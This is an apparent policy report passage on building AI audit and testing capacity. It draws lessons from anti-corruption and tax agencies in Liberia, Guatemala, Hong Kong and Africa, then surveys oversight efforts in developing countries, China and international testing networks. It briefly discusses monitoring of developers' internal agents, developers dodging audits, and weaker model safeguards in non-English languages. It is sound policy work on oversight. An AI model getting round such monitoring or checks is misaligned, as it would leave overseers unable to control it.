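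Too much pressure can also destroy an agency's existing capability. A complicated tax code with high rates gives taxpayers a strong reason to offer bribes and collectors many chances to take them. Once most collectors take bribes, simplifying the code may not make the agency honest again.

Andrews and colleagues recommend "problem-driven iterative adaptation" instead of importing a finished institution. People in the country pick a problem that matters to them, and someone with authority lets them try unusual solutions. They test one on a small scale and adjust it based on the results. Solutions that work then spread through networks of people who face the same problem. Andrews and colleagues compare travelling from St Louis to the west coast of America in 2015, with a map, to making the same journey in 1804, when an expedition had no map and had to learn the route as it went. Auditing a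 frontier AI developer is more like the 1804 journey, whereas auditing a company's accounts is more like travelling with the map.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because imported laws look like mimicry if the agency fails and like sensible borrowing if it succeeds. Andrews and colleagues also teach their method to officials around the world, which gives them a stake in it, though they say it is no silver bullet. There is stronger evidence that the usual approach fails than that theirs succeeds.

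### Pockets of effectiveness

Some public agencies work well in states that mostly function poorly. Researchers call them pockets of effectiveness, and Michael Roll's *The Politics of Public Sector Performance* (2014) collects studies of them. One is Nigeria's food and drug agency in the early 2000s. Its head, the pharmacist Dora Akunyili, went after counterfeit medicines by testing products, raiding markets and blacklisting foreign manufacturers. In 2003 gunmen fired at her car and a bullet grazed her head. She kept her job and the president's support. The agency resembles an AI testing institute more than most agencies in this literature do, because its staff had to find hidden faults in products that other people badly wanted to sell.

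McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) argues that a state with few good officials should concentrate them. They achieve little when scattered across the government, but together they can build an organisation with its own standards. The same reasoning probably applies to scarce AI testers. If a government sends one tester to each of 20 ministries, no ministry can run a serious test for biological risks, while a single team of 20 could run several.

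An earlier article by McDonnell compares Ghana's best agencies with historical cases, including early 20th-century China, according to the Kellogg Institute. China's salt tax inspectorate was founded in 1913 to guarantee a foreign loan. Chinese and foreign officials worked there in pairs, and both sides had to sign for withdrawals from its accounts. The inspectorate recruited by examination and collected taxes fairly reliably while warlords fought over much of the country.

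Many pockets of effectiveness don't last. The performance of Ghana's finance ministry, for example, has risen and fallen since independence, according to *The Politics of Bureaucratic 'Pockets of Effectiveness'*. *Political Settlement Dynamics and the Emergence and Decline of Bureaucratic Pockets*, which also covers Ghana's central bank and revenue authority, finds that such agencies are more likely to endure where political power is concentrated. This is a problem for democracies, where an agency's protector can lose the next election. Andrews and colleagues note that in India, a reform that depends on one determined official often disappears when that official moves on.

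The institutions in the table all tried to stop powerful people from cheating, and all but Hong Kong's relied heavily on foreign experts, donors or contractors.

| Institution | Years | Main power | Who paid | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMAP, Liberia | 2006–2010 | Foreign experts had to co-sign payments | Donors | It handed over to Liberians, and later governments weakened related bodies |
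| CICIG, Guatemala | 2007–2019 | It investigated crimes and joined prosecutions | Donors | A president it was investigating closed it |
| Anti-corruption commission, Hong Kong | Since 1974 | It can investigate and arrest suspects | The government | Still operating |
| Semi-autonomous tax agencies, Africa | Mostly since the 1990s | They collect taxes outside normal civil service rules | Governments, with help from donors | Most survive, with uneven results |
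| Private import inspection | Mostly 1980s–2000s | Firms checked goods before shipment | Usually the importing government | Customs services took most of the work back |

### Liberia's second signature

In 2005, two years after Liberia's civil war ended, audits commissioned by the European Commission found widespread corruption, including in the interim government. Donors threatened to stop all aid. According to UNMIL, the UN peacekeeping mission, the government accepted the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP) only when it realised the threat was real.

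GEMAP placed foreign financial controllers beside Liberian managers in key agencies and state companies, including the port, the airport and the forestry authority. Both had to sign before any major payment could go out, so a controller could stop a payment that had no receipt or wasn't in the budget. This gave staff a reason to keep proper records. The controllers also moved wages from cash to bank accounts, which made it harder to collect pay for workers who didn't exist.

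*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Liberian government's revenue rose by 37% in the first year, after people began making payments through banks. The time needed for customs paperwork at the port fell from seven days to less than two. Checks on fuel purchases saved an estimated $9.5 million in 2009. That was a large sum for Liberia, whose whole government budget had been about $80 million when President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf took office in 2006. Britain now spends more than that on AISI each year.

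GEMAP probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because Sirleaf supported it publicly and the economy was recovering from a war. The American aid agency USAID both paid for these activities and commissioned the evaluation. One of the controllers left early after a conflict of interest came to light in a software purchase.

The programme did worse when it took on new work near the end. An adviser reached Monrovia's city government in February 2010 and found no organised list of taxpayers and no credible accounts. The adviser had left the country by mid-April, when only four months of the programme remained.

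Liberian controllers, some of them returning from abroad, took over the power to co-sign in autumn 2009. Six months later the contractor reported no serious backsliding, but that was early, and it was checking its own work. Coleman and Spatz (2022) say that later governments gradually hollowed out Liberia's oversight bodies. In 2018 President George Weah sent the legislature a bill to end fixed terms for the heads of several of them, including the revenue authority and the internal audit agency. The House passed it quickly, but the Senate rejected it.

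Liberia's internal audit agency has become more professional, but the defence ministry has reportedly denied its auditors access, according to Transparency International Defence & Security's *GDI 2025 Liberia Country Brief* (2026).

### Guatemala's commission

In 2006 Guatemala asked the UN to help it deal with criminal networks that had survived its civil war and infiltrated the state. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) started the next year. It could investigate, propose laws and join a prosecution as a co-plaintiff, but it had to rely on Guatemalan prosecutors and police to make arrests, search buildings and tap phones. The United States gave $44.5 million over 12 years, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2019) from WOLA, an advocacy group that supported the commission. That is about $3.7 million a year, similar to the estimated cost of one AAL-3 audit, though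 other donors contributed too.

CICIG helped bring more than 120 cases and win more than 400 convictions. In 2015 an investigation of customs fraud forced Guatemala's president to resign. The commission also persuaded the country to adopt tools such as supervised wiretaps and plea deals for cooperating witnesses.

CICIG's wider effects are harder to measure. Crisis Group estimates that CICIG contributed to a net reduction of more than 4,500 homicides between 2007 and 2017, based partly on a comparison with other countries in the region. Farah, in *The End of the CICIG Era*, is more doubtful, because murders also fell in neighbouring El Salvador and Honduras. Farah also reports that 98% of crimes still went unpunished in 2018, about the same as in 2002. WOLA reports that the share of violent crimes that went unpunished fell from 98% to 87% between 2008 and 2016. The two sets of figures cover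 different crimes and years, so both could be right.

CICIG's success made it powerful enemies. It began investigating business leaders over illegal campaign money, and President Jimmy Morales faced allegations of taking about $1 million in illegal donations. Business leaders hired lobbyists in Washington, and the Trump administration's support faded. In August 2018 Morales announced that the commission had a year to leave, according to Americas Quarterly. The Constitutional Court ruled against the government's attempt to end the commission's mandate, but the government ignored the ruling. The commission closed even though about 70% of Guatemalans had confidence in it in 2017.

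Farah blames CICIG for part of this. Its mandate was vague, its cases came to look political, and it acted as if it were permanent, so it did too little to prepare local institutions to take over. In its early years it also had no internal affairs unit or counterintelligence programme, although it was investigating people skilled at infiltrating organisations.

Guatemala kept one body built to work with CICIG, a special prosecutor's office called FECI. Under Attorney General Consuelo Porras, critics accused FECI of prosecuting the government's opponents, judges and journalists. AP's *Nuevo fiscal general de Guatemala asume el cargo* reports that in May 2026 a new attorney general announced its closure because the public no longer trusted it. He says Porras dismissed 800 to 1,000 employees over eight years, according to AP's *Guatemala’s new attorney general vows to dismantle predecessor’s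 ‘repressive’ legacy* (2026). Porras has denied the accusations against her.

### Why Hong Kong's commission lasted

Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) opened in February 1974, after Peter Godber, a senior police officer, fled the colony while under investigation for hiding a fortune abroad. The commission reported to the governor instead of the police. According to ICAC's own history, the commission brought Godber back from England, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. It also taught the public about corruption and helped government departments prevent it.

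By October 1977 the commission had arrested 260 police officers, according to the scholar Robert Klitgaard in the magazine For A Change. That month, police officers attacked its offices. Governor Murray MacLehose considered using British troops, according to the South China Morning Post, but then offered a partial amnesty for offences committed before 1977. *Allegations of bribery and corruption in Hong Kong* (1978), a confidential background note by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, calls the episode a "near mutiny".

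The amnesty let many corrupt officers escape prosecution, but it may have saved the commission, which could still pursue new crimes. An AI regulator that wanted developers to disclose incidents promptly could start with a similar amnesty for old ones, though this would be harder to justify if those incidents had hurt people.

In *Anti-corruption*, Hui and Lo list many reasons for Hong Kong's success, including strong political will, independence, sweeping legal powers and high civil service pay. With so many possible causes and only one city, nobody can say which ones mattered. As a colonial governor, MacLehose also didn't need to win an election. Many other places have set up anti-corruption agencies. *It takes a whole society* says these have "an indifferent record at best", although it considers Botswana, Georgia and New South Wales successes.

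### Tax agencies that slipped

Starting in the 1990s, many African governments moved tax collection from their finance ministries to semi-autonomous agencies that could set their own pay and dismiss corrupt staff. Uganda's agency opened in 1991 and paid several times the normal civil service salary. Tax revenue rose from about 7% of national income to about 12% within six years, but then it stalled and corruption returned.

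Odd-Helge Fjeldstad, who studied the Ugandan and Tanzanian tax agencies, found that relatives expected more help from well-paid tax officials, which could leave the officials short of money despite their high pay. When Tanzania's agency opened in 1996, it rejected more than a third of the old tax staff. Some of them became tax advisers to private companies, where they could use their friendships with former colleagues. AI developers get a similar advantage when they hire former auditors.

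South Africa's revenue service had a much better reputation, but the agency declined quickly after a new head took over in 2014. The new leadership broke up the unit that handled the largest companies, and around 200 managers lost their positions. An official inquiry later described a massive failure of integrity and governance. An agency's independence is fragile if a president can choose its head with few constraints.

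A comparison of many countries gives weaker evidence for both the gains and the declines than these well-known cases do. The economist Roel Dom (2019) found no robust evidence that semi-autonomous agencies raised revenue in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments often created them along with other reforms, so the early improvements may have had other causes.

### Inspectors for hire

Other governments stopped relying on their own customs officers and hired private firms. Before goods left for Indonesia, for example, the Swiss firm SGS checked what they were and how much they were worth. This made it harder for importers to bribe an official at the port to accept a false value.

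The economist Dean Yang published two studies of these programmes in 2008. Across many countries, the annual growth rate of import duties was 15 to 30 percentage points higher after inspections began, while other taxes showed no similar change. This suggests that the inspections, and not just a growing economy, caused the increase.

The second study found that inspection had a serious limit, because importers could switch to another way of avoiding duty. The Philippines had exempted small shipments from inspection. When the government extended inspection to smaller shipments from some countries, importers used that exemption less but began sending more goods through special export zones, where they paid no duty. Yang couldn't rule out that total evasion stayed the same. The shift was larger for goods with high tariffs, whose importers had more to gain by switching.

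José Anson, Olivier Cadot and Marcelo Olarreaga (2006) concluded that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, had no clear effect in Indonesia and increased fraud in Argentina. An inspection report achieves little if customs officials don't compare it with the importer's declaration.

AI developers may also try to avoid audits. A company could keep a training run just below the size at which Illinois requires an audit, or keep its most dangerous model for internal use if auditors examine only public ones. A regulator that watched only the audited models might then see steady improvement while the total risk stayed the same.

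### Which lessons carry over to AI

*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) discusses how governments should set up AI institutions. None of the other sources is about AI, so the lessons below are inferences.

The successful agencies are only weak evidence that protected hiring and pay make an agency work. Nearly all of them had some freedom from ordinary civil service rules, but so did the tax agencies whose performance later declined, and writers tend to choose agencies already known for succeeding. High pay also had a different purpose. It was supposed to keep customs officers from needing bribes. A government would need it to keep AI testers from joining OpenAI, and no government can match the best private offers for long.

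The lesson about hiring holds up better than the one about pay. An AI institute should be able to hire specialists quickly, without a minister choosing them, and dismiss those who do poor work. It also needs to review salaries every year. AISI's technical allowance is a good idea, but a fixed allowance would become less attractive if salaries at AI developers kept rising.

A new agency with few staff should start with a narrow task. GEMAP did best at controlling payments and worst at repairing a city government, which it tried in its last few months. Stix likewise warns that an AI institution that coordinates too many efforts will spread its resources too thinly.

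The main objection is that the technology changes quickly. A test of a chatbot may be useless for the AI agent that replaces it, whereas a manual for approving petty cash stays useful for decades. An institute that spends two years perfecting one test could finish after the danger has moved elsewhere, as the importers did in the Philippines. Stix also points out that new institutions are hard to change, so a narrow remit could become permanent. Legislators could avoid this by giving an institute one problem to start with, such as whether models can help amateurs make biological weapons, and leaving it free to change its methods. The law should also specify when the institute will review its remit.

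A political sponsor was even more important in these cases. Liberians in and out of government told Cohen and colleagues that Sirleaf's support was GEMAP's most important asset, and CICIG was in trouble once it lost Washington's support. Yet a sponsor can't always get an order carried out. Researchers in the Indian state of Rajasthan worked with a senior officer to try several reforms in randomly chosen police stations. For some reforms, such as new work schedules, the chosen stations ended up no different from the others because nobody had made the change.

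Advice to find a political sponsor may also be of little use in a rich country. The United States can afford AI testers and knows how to run an agency, so where it fails to use that money and expertise, it may lack the political will. CICIG faced people with links to organised crime, while AI auditors would face developers, which are legal businesses that sometimes ask for outside review. But developers have far more money for lobbying, and many politicians want them to succeed.

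An AI oversight body should prepare for its sponsor's departure. It could give its leaders staggered fixed terms and draw its money from a levy as well as the government budget. Fixed terms in Liberia survived because abolishing them required the consent of a second legislative chamber. Such rules slow an attack on an agency but rarely stop a government willing to ignore the courts.

GEMAP's controllers could change behaviour immediately because money didn't move without their signatures, whereas an embedded AI evaluator can usually only write a report. A developer could give an outside evaluator similar power by agreeing not to switch off the monitoring of its internal agents unless the evaluator co-signs the decision. The evaluator would then share responsibility for the decision, so a different organisation should audit it.

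The last candidate is establishing local control before donors leave. In AI, this would mean a government gradually taking over work now done by charities and contractors. It should be easier than in Liberia, because a rich government can pay the staff as soon as it decides to, but it may not bother while philanthropists are paying. A foundation could cover 80% of a new testing team's costs in the first year and 20 percentage points less each year after that, with the government paying the rest. If the government missed its second payment, the foundation would still have time to look for another organization to host the team.

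Each outside specialist should also work with a permanent official from the beginning. Liberia's adviser on internet policy had no local counterpart, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that the work would last. The EU's AI Office could make the same mistake if its contractors deliver finished tests and leave.

FECI shows the danger of handing over too much too soon. A government could use a testing institute with access to every company's most capable models to punish one developer or help another. Donors should therefore insist on fixed terms for the institute's leaders and outside inspection of its work before they transfer the staff and equipment, because they will have little influence afterwards.

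## AI oversight capacity outside the West

Several developing countries have announced AI regulators that haven't opened. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that Ghana and Rwanda each promised a Responsible AI Office in 2023, and that neither was operating in April 2026. Indonesia has been waiting for an AI ethics council since 2020. Bangladesh's new policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, though the country's major government databases can't exchange data. Its proposed data authority will probably start with about a dozen officials, most of whom know nothing about machine learning.

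This looks like isomorphic mimicry. Chowdhury and Das used to work in Bangladesh's civil service and know how its ministries staff a new agency. But their article is a short commentary, and its title overstates the case. The documents from these four countries are policies and strategies, not laws, so there is little in them to enforce yet. Rwanda had raised only $1.2 million of the $76.5 million its policy needed, but that was in 2023, the first year of a five-year programme.

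Chowdhury and Das recommend connecting government databases first, funding one regulator with real authority, training civil servants, and concentrating on two or three sectors. They also warn about who writes the policies. Nigeria's 2025 strategy drew on a Google report that recommended cloud services, which Google sells. Google also committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy.

### Money, computers and skills

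*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, puts India's initial budget for AI trust and safety at about $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million. The institutes in Canada, the EU, Britain and the United States each received between $36.5 million and $82 million in 2025. India's allocation would pay for two AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimate of their price. The comparison is rough, because the brief lists $65 million for Britain's AISI, while AISI itself reports £66 million a year, which is considerably more.

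Dias used desk research, a working group and interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. These methods can show what kinds of problems people run into but not how common they are. The working group included staff from Microsoft and Mastercard, and many of the brief's success stories are about organisations whose staff contributed to the brief.

Many of the people Dias interviewed called the shortage of computing power a major obstacle. Dias's figures suggest that the shortage matters less for simple tests. Stanford researchers tested 30 language models on 42 tasks, which cost $38,001 in fees for closed models and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for open ones. Assuming $3 per processor hour, the total is about $97,000. Tests of today's AI agents can need far more computing power.

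*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a study of AI for reading fetal ultrasound scans that ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and analysed the results. A donated computer would not have given the hospitals the expertise and authority they lacked.

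Dias recommends five strategies: decide which risks to check, choose the methods, build capacity, set criteria and cooperate with other countries. Deciding which risks to check is easy to neglect. A widely used test of bias in language models does not cover caste, so Indian evaluators had to adapt it before it could detect one of the country's main forms of discrimination. When money is short, Dias would give priority to critical uses such as health care and to checks on organisations' procedures. That is sensible, but the brief covers many options and includes little about which ones have worked, so a ministry with $2 million would need a much shorter list.

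Demand for assurance is also weak. One interviewee said the companies buying it in developing countries mainly have foreign clients and want to satisfy rules such as the EU's AI Act. A local audit firm might therefore find its first customers among exporters.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries into four types by what they can do and what they want. Most African Union members put development first. The ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia try to balance different sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want more control over their own technology and regulations. Small island states mostly work within frameworks set by others.

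This is a useful warning against offering every country the same programme. A Pacific island might welcome ready-made tests, while India might reject a programme run by foreigners. But the types are very broad. ASEAN, for example, includes both Singapore, which leads international AI tests, and Laos. Cai and Guan measure capability with indicators such as computing infrastructure and research, but they judge what governments want from strategies, draft laws and budgets, which are more open to interpretation. Some of the numbers also need care, since the report gives the United States more than 5,400 data centres in one chapter and 4,438 in another.

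### What five governments have chosen

| Place | Who does the work | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A university-based AI safety institute and a government-backed testing foundation | Runs international tests on its own platform | Little legal hold over foreign developers |
| India | An AI safety institute that works through universities and other partners | A huge market and many engineers | A small budget, and no seat in the international network |
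| Kenya | An AI safety institute | Can write and mark tests in Kiswahili | No documented computing power of its own |
| Brazil | The data protection authority and sector regulators, under a proposed law | Existing legal powers over personal data | The AI law was still a bill in February 2026 |
| Cayman Islands | The financial regulator and the ombudsman, under a government plan | Regulators that already know the local companies | No specialist AI regulator |

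Singapore is a rich city-state whose budget few countries can match, but others can use Moonshot, a free toolkit published by its testing foundation. India announced its institute in January 2025 and chose to spread the work across existing research groups. This is quicker than building a large laboratory, but it could leave no single team able to test a frontier model thoroughly.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require risk assessments for some systems and, according to Dias, let regulators accredit professional auditors. The bill would also have the data protection authority coordinate the other regulators. That authority has already influenced a large AI developer. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and it lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to give users more information and a way to object.

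The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people, would rely more on existing institutions. Deasey-Weinstein, the official who leads the territory's AI strategy, says in the opinion piece *When the framework doesn't fit* that a separate AI regulator would make no sense at that scale. The government is still "looking to embed" AI oversight in bodies such as the financial regulator. Deasey-Weinstein adds that even the EU has fallen behind in enforcing its AI Act, and that a small territory can get every relevant decision-maker into one room and try something within months.

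The Cayman plan seems right for AI that local banks use. A financial regulator already deals with those banks and may need only a few people who understand AI. It could do little to check whether OpenAI protects its model weights, but a new Cayman AI regulator could do no more.

### China's compulsory tests

China requires tests that most Western governments only encourage. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess its safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process, or about 18 a month. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, though probably in much more depth.

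Technical requirements from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, show how the tests work. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company can do this itself or hire a third party. The regulator's local offices then review the results and can question the model themselves.

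Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says. The list begins with content that threatens state power or "core socialist values", then covers subjects such as discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. It has little about whether a model could help make a bioweapon or escape human control. A 90% pass mark also allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, which would be far too many if the questions were about weapons. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company keeps for internal use.

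China has shown that a state can test hundreds of AI services before release. Like other public auditors, the officials who review these tests don't rely on developers for work, but one purpose of the tests is censorship. China would need different questions and specialists to use this system to test for catastrophic risks.

Some Chinese researchers are interested in AI risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops its own models, published a framework for managing these risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework refers to third-party audits, which shows that the idea has reached China, but it is voluntary and the reference is not evidence that anyone has carried one out.

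A foreign auditor would face serious legal obstacles in China. The country's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to documents and data related to national security, which could easily include a frontier model's weights. That March, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees.

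A country that blocks foreign inspectors can later let them in. For more than a decade, China kept the PCAOB, the American board that inspects audit firms, from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if this continued, and in August 2022 China agreed to inspections. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, and found serious deficiencies in seven of them.

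The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. A Chinese AI developer that sells mostly at home would have less to lose by refusing. The United States is also unlikely to let Chinese auditors examine OpenAI's weights. For now, outsiders can test models that Chinese developers release for download, as METR has done with DeepSeek and Qwen models, but they can't learn about a company's security or its unreleased models this way.

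### Auditing without a frontier developer at home

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect, but they have hospitals, banks and government offices that use AI and are subject to local law. Dias thinks tests of complete systems are especially important in developing countries, because local companies often adapt models that someone else released. A test of the original model would miss any problems the adaptation introduced.

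In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine locations. The pilot confirmed that the right test depends heavily on how the AI is used, since errors are far less tolerable in a clinic than in customer service. One tester, based in Canada and Sweden, worked with a Taiwanese company that makes recruitment software. Countries without their own testers could start with partnerships like this, as long as local staff learn to do the work.

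Countries can also look for failures in their own languages that a developer in California may never notice. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports a joint test of two downloadable models in ten languages. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though generally within about 10–15%. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes warned the user about a harmful request but then partly answered it.

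Each language had only a few reviewers, and the results came from a single run. Both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are now old, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current models. But the method takes little enough labour that almost any government could repeat it. The full set had 699 questions, so two models would produce about 1,400 answers per language. If each answer takes three minutes to judge, one person could judge them all in 70 hours, and having three people each judge them all would take 210 hours in total. Translation would take additional time. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations weren't good enough and that the questions had to be adapted to each culture.

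Developers' claims about their own security and unreleased models are much harder to check from abroad. A large market gives a government some influence over developers. Dias reports that India accounts for 16% of visits to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, and Meta's response to Brazil's data authority suggests that a developer will change its practices to keep operating in such a market. Small countries have less bargaining power. Dias also warns that the United States might respond to new rules with trade threats, as it has with the EU, and that countries dependent on foreign aid could find these hard to resist.

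A cheaper option is to read audits done elsewhere. The redacted reports that Illinois will require from 2028 will be public, so a team of two or three people in Nairobi or Brasília could compare them with what developers tell local customers, and ask whether anyone had run the safety tests in Kiswahili or Portuguese. The team couldn't verify the auditor's evidence, but it would know far more than a ministry that relied on a developer's sales staff.

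### Joint testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran Vij and colleagues' test. Governments set up the network in 2024 to develop shared methods. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India and China aren't members, although Dias says both have an AI safety institute or similar agency.

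Later in 2025 the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in this exercise or in the earlier language test. The models were run with Singapore's platform and scoring tools.

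To reach this finding, Adan and colleagues coded what each member did in the network's three published exercises. They also examined 12 African evaluation projects. African researchers often designed the tests, but they had a high degree of independence in only two projects. One was by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that paid for its computing with a grant, and the other was by South African researchers who mainly used their universities' own machines. Researchers who designed a test but relied on someone else's computers or free credits had partial independence at most.

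Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The documents also can't show whether Kenya wanted a different role. There is no record of Canada running a model either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation.

Still, the division of work had a practical drawback. The automated scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead part of an exercise, get direct access to the models and computing power, and keep the right to reuse the tools and publish separately. The computing power needn't cost much. Dias puts the price of Google's most powerful graphics processors at $64,000 a month,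 so even two months for Kenya's institute would cost less than $130,000.

So far the exercises have improved methods more than they have held developers to account. Vij and colleagues labelled the models A and B in the language test results, so readers can't tell which one did worse. Naming the models would put more pressure on their developers, but it might also make companies less willing to help test closed models.

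In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, record them and bring out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute separately advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. This may be the network's most useful advice for a new institute.

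### Regional bodies

Neighbouring countries could pool their testers. Ten governments that each paid $500,000 a year could together employ 20 specialists at the $250,000 per person assumed earlier, and probably more at local salaries. Each government could afford two on its own. Drug regulators in southern Africa have worked in a similar way since 2013, assessing some medicines jointly while each country still decides whether to license them.

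No regional body yet has a team with the right to demand access to frontier AI. ASEAN has a voluntary guide to AI governance and a template for assessing risks, and Singapore's national AI programme has built tests in several Southeast Asian languages, all of which are useful to share. Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will soon act as a single bloc. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as local-language data and the price of computing power, and suggest that regions accept one another's testing tools.

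Testing in a shared language is probably the best place to start. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all use Kiswahili, so one team could test models for all three without first settling which AI risks their governments consider acceptable. But the host country shouldn't control all the machines, or the other members could end up in the position Kenya was in during the joint tests.

### What the 2026 declarations add

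On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". It is almost certainly the joint statement that nearly 30 countries now support.

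Twenty countries and the European Commission initially signed a statement calling for global oversight of frontier AI models. These signatories included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not India, Brazil, China or the United States. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the statement is not binding and creates no testing programme. The statement also doesn't specify who would pay for evaluation in countries that can't afford it.

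Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He wants governments to enforce existing laws against AI companies instead, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This would be quicker, but would mainly help places with strong regulators, such as the EU. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to make the largest developers follow the statement. That might work even without the US federal government, because developers want to sell in these places.

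It is easier to get countries to sign a statement that asks less of them. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, backed a New Delhi summit declaration that contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

Only nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), but they include Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories agreed on 9 November to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, so Sierra Leone could use test results that it could never afford to produce. But the companies promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements",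 which lets them keep choosing their evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power.

Cai and Guan would measure inclusion by whether developing countries can evaluate models, build datasets and regulate what their governments buy, since they point out that it isn't hard to get those countries onto a list of signatories. A first test of the Paris repository will be whether it contains any results in Krio, which most people in Sierra Leone speak.
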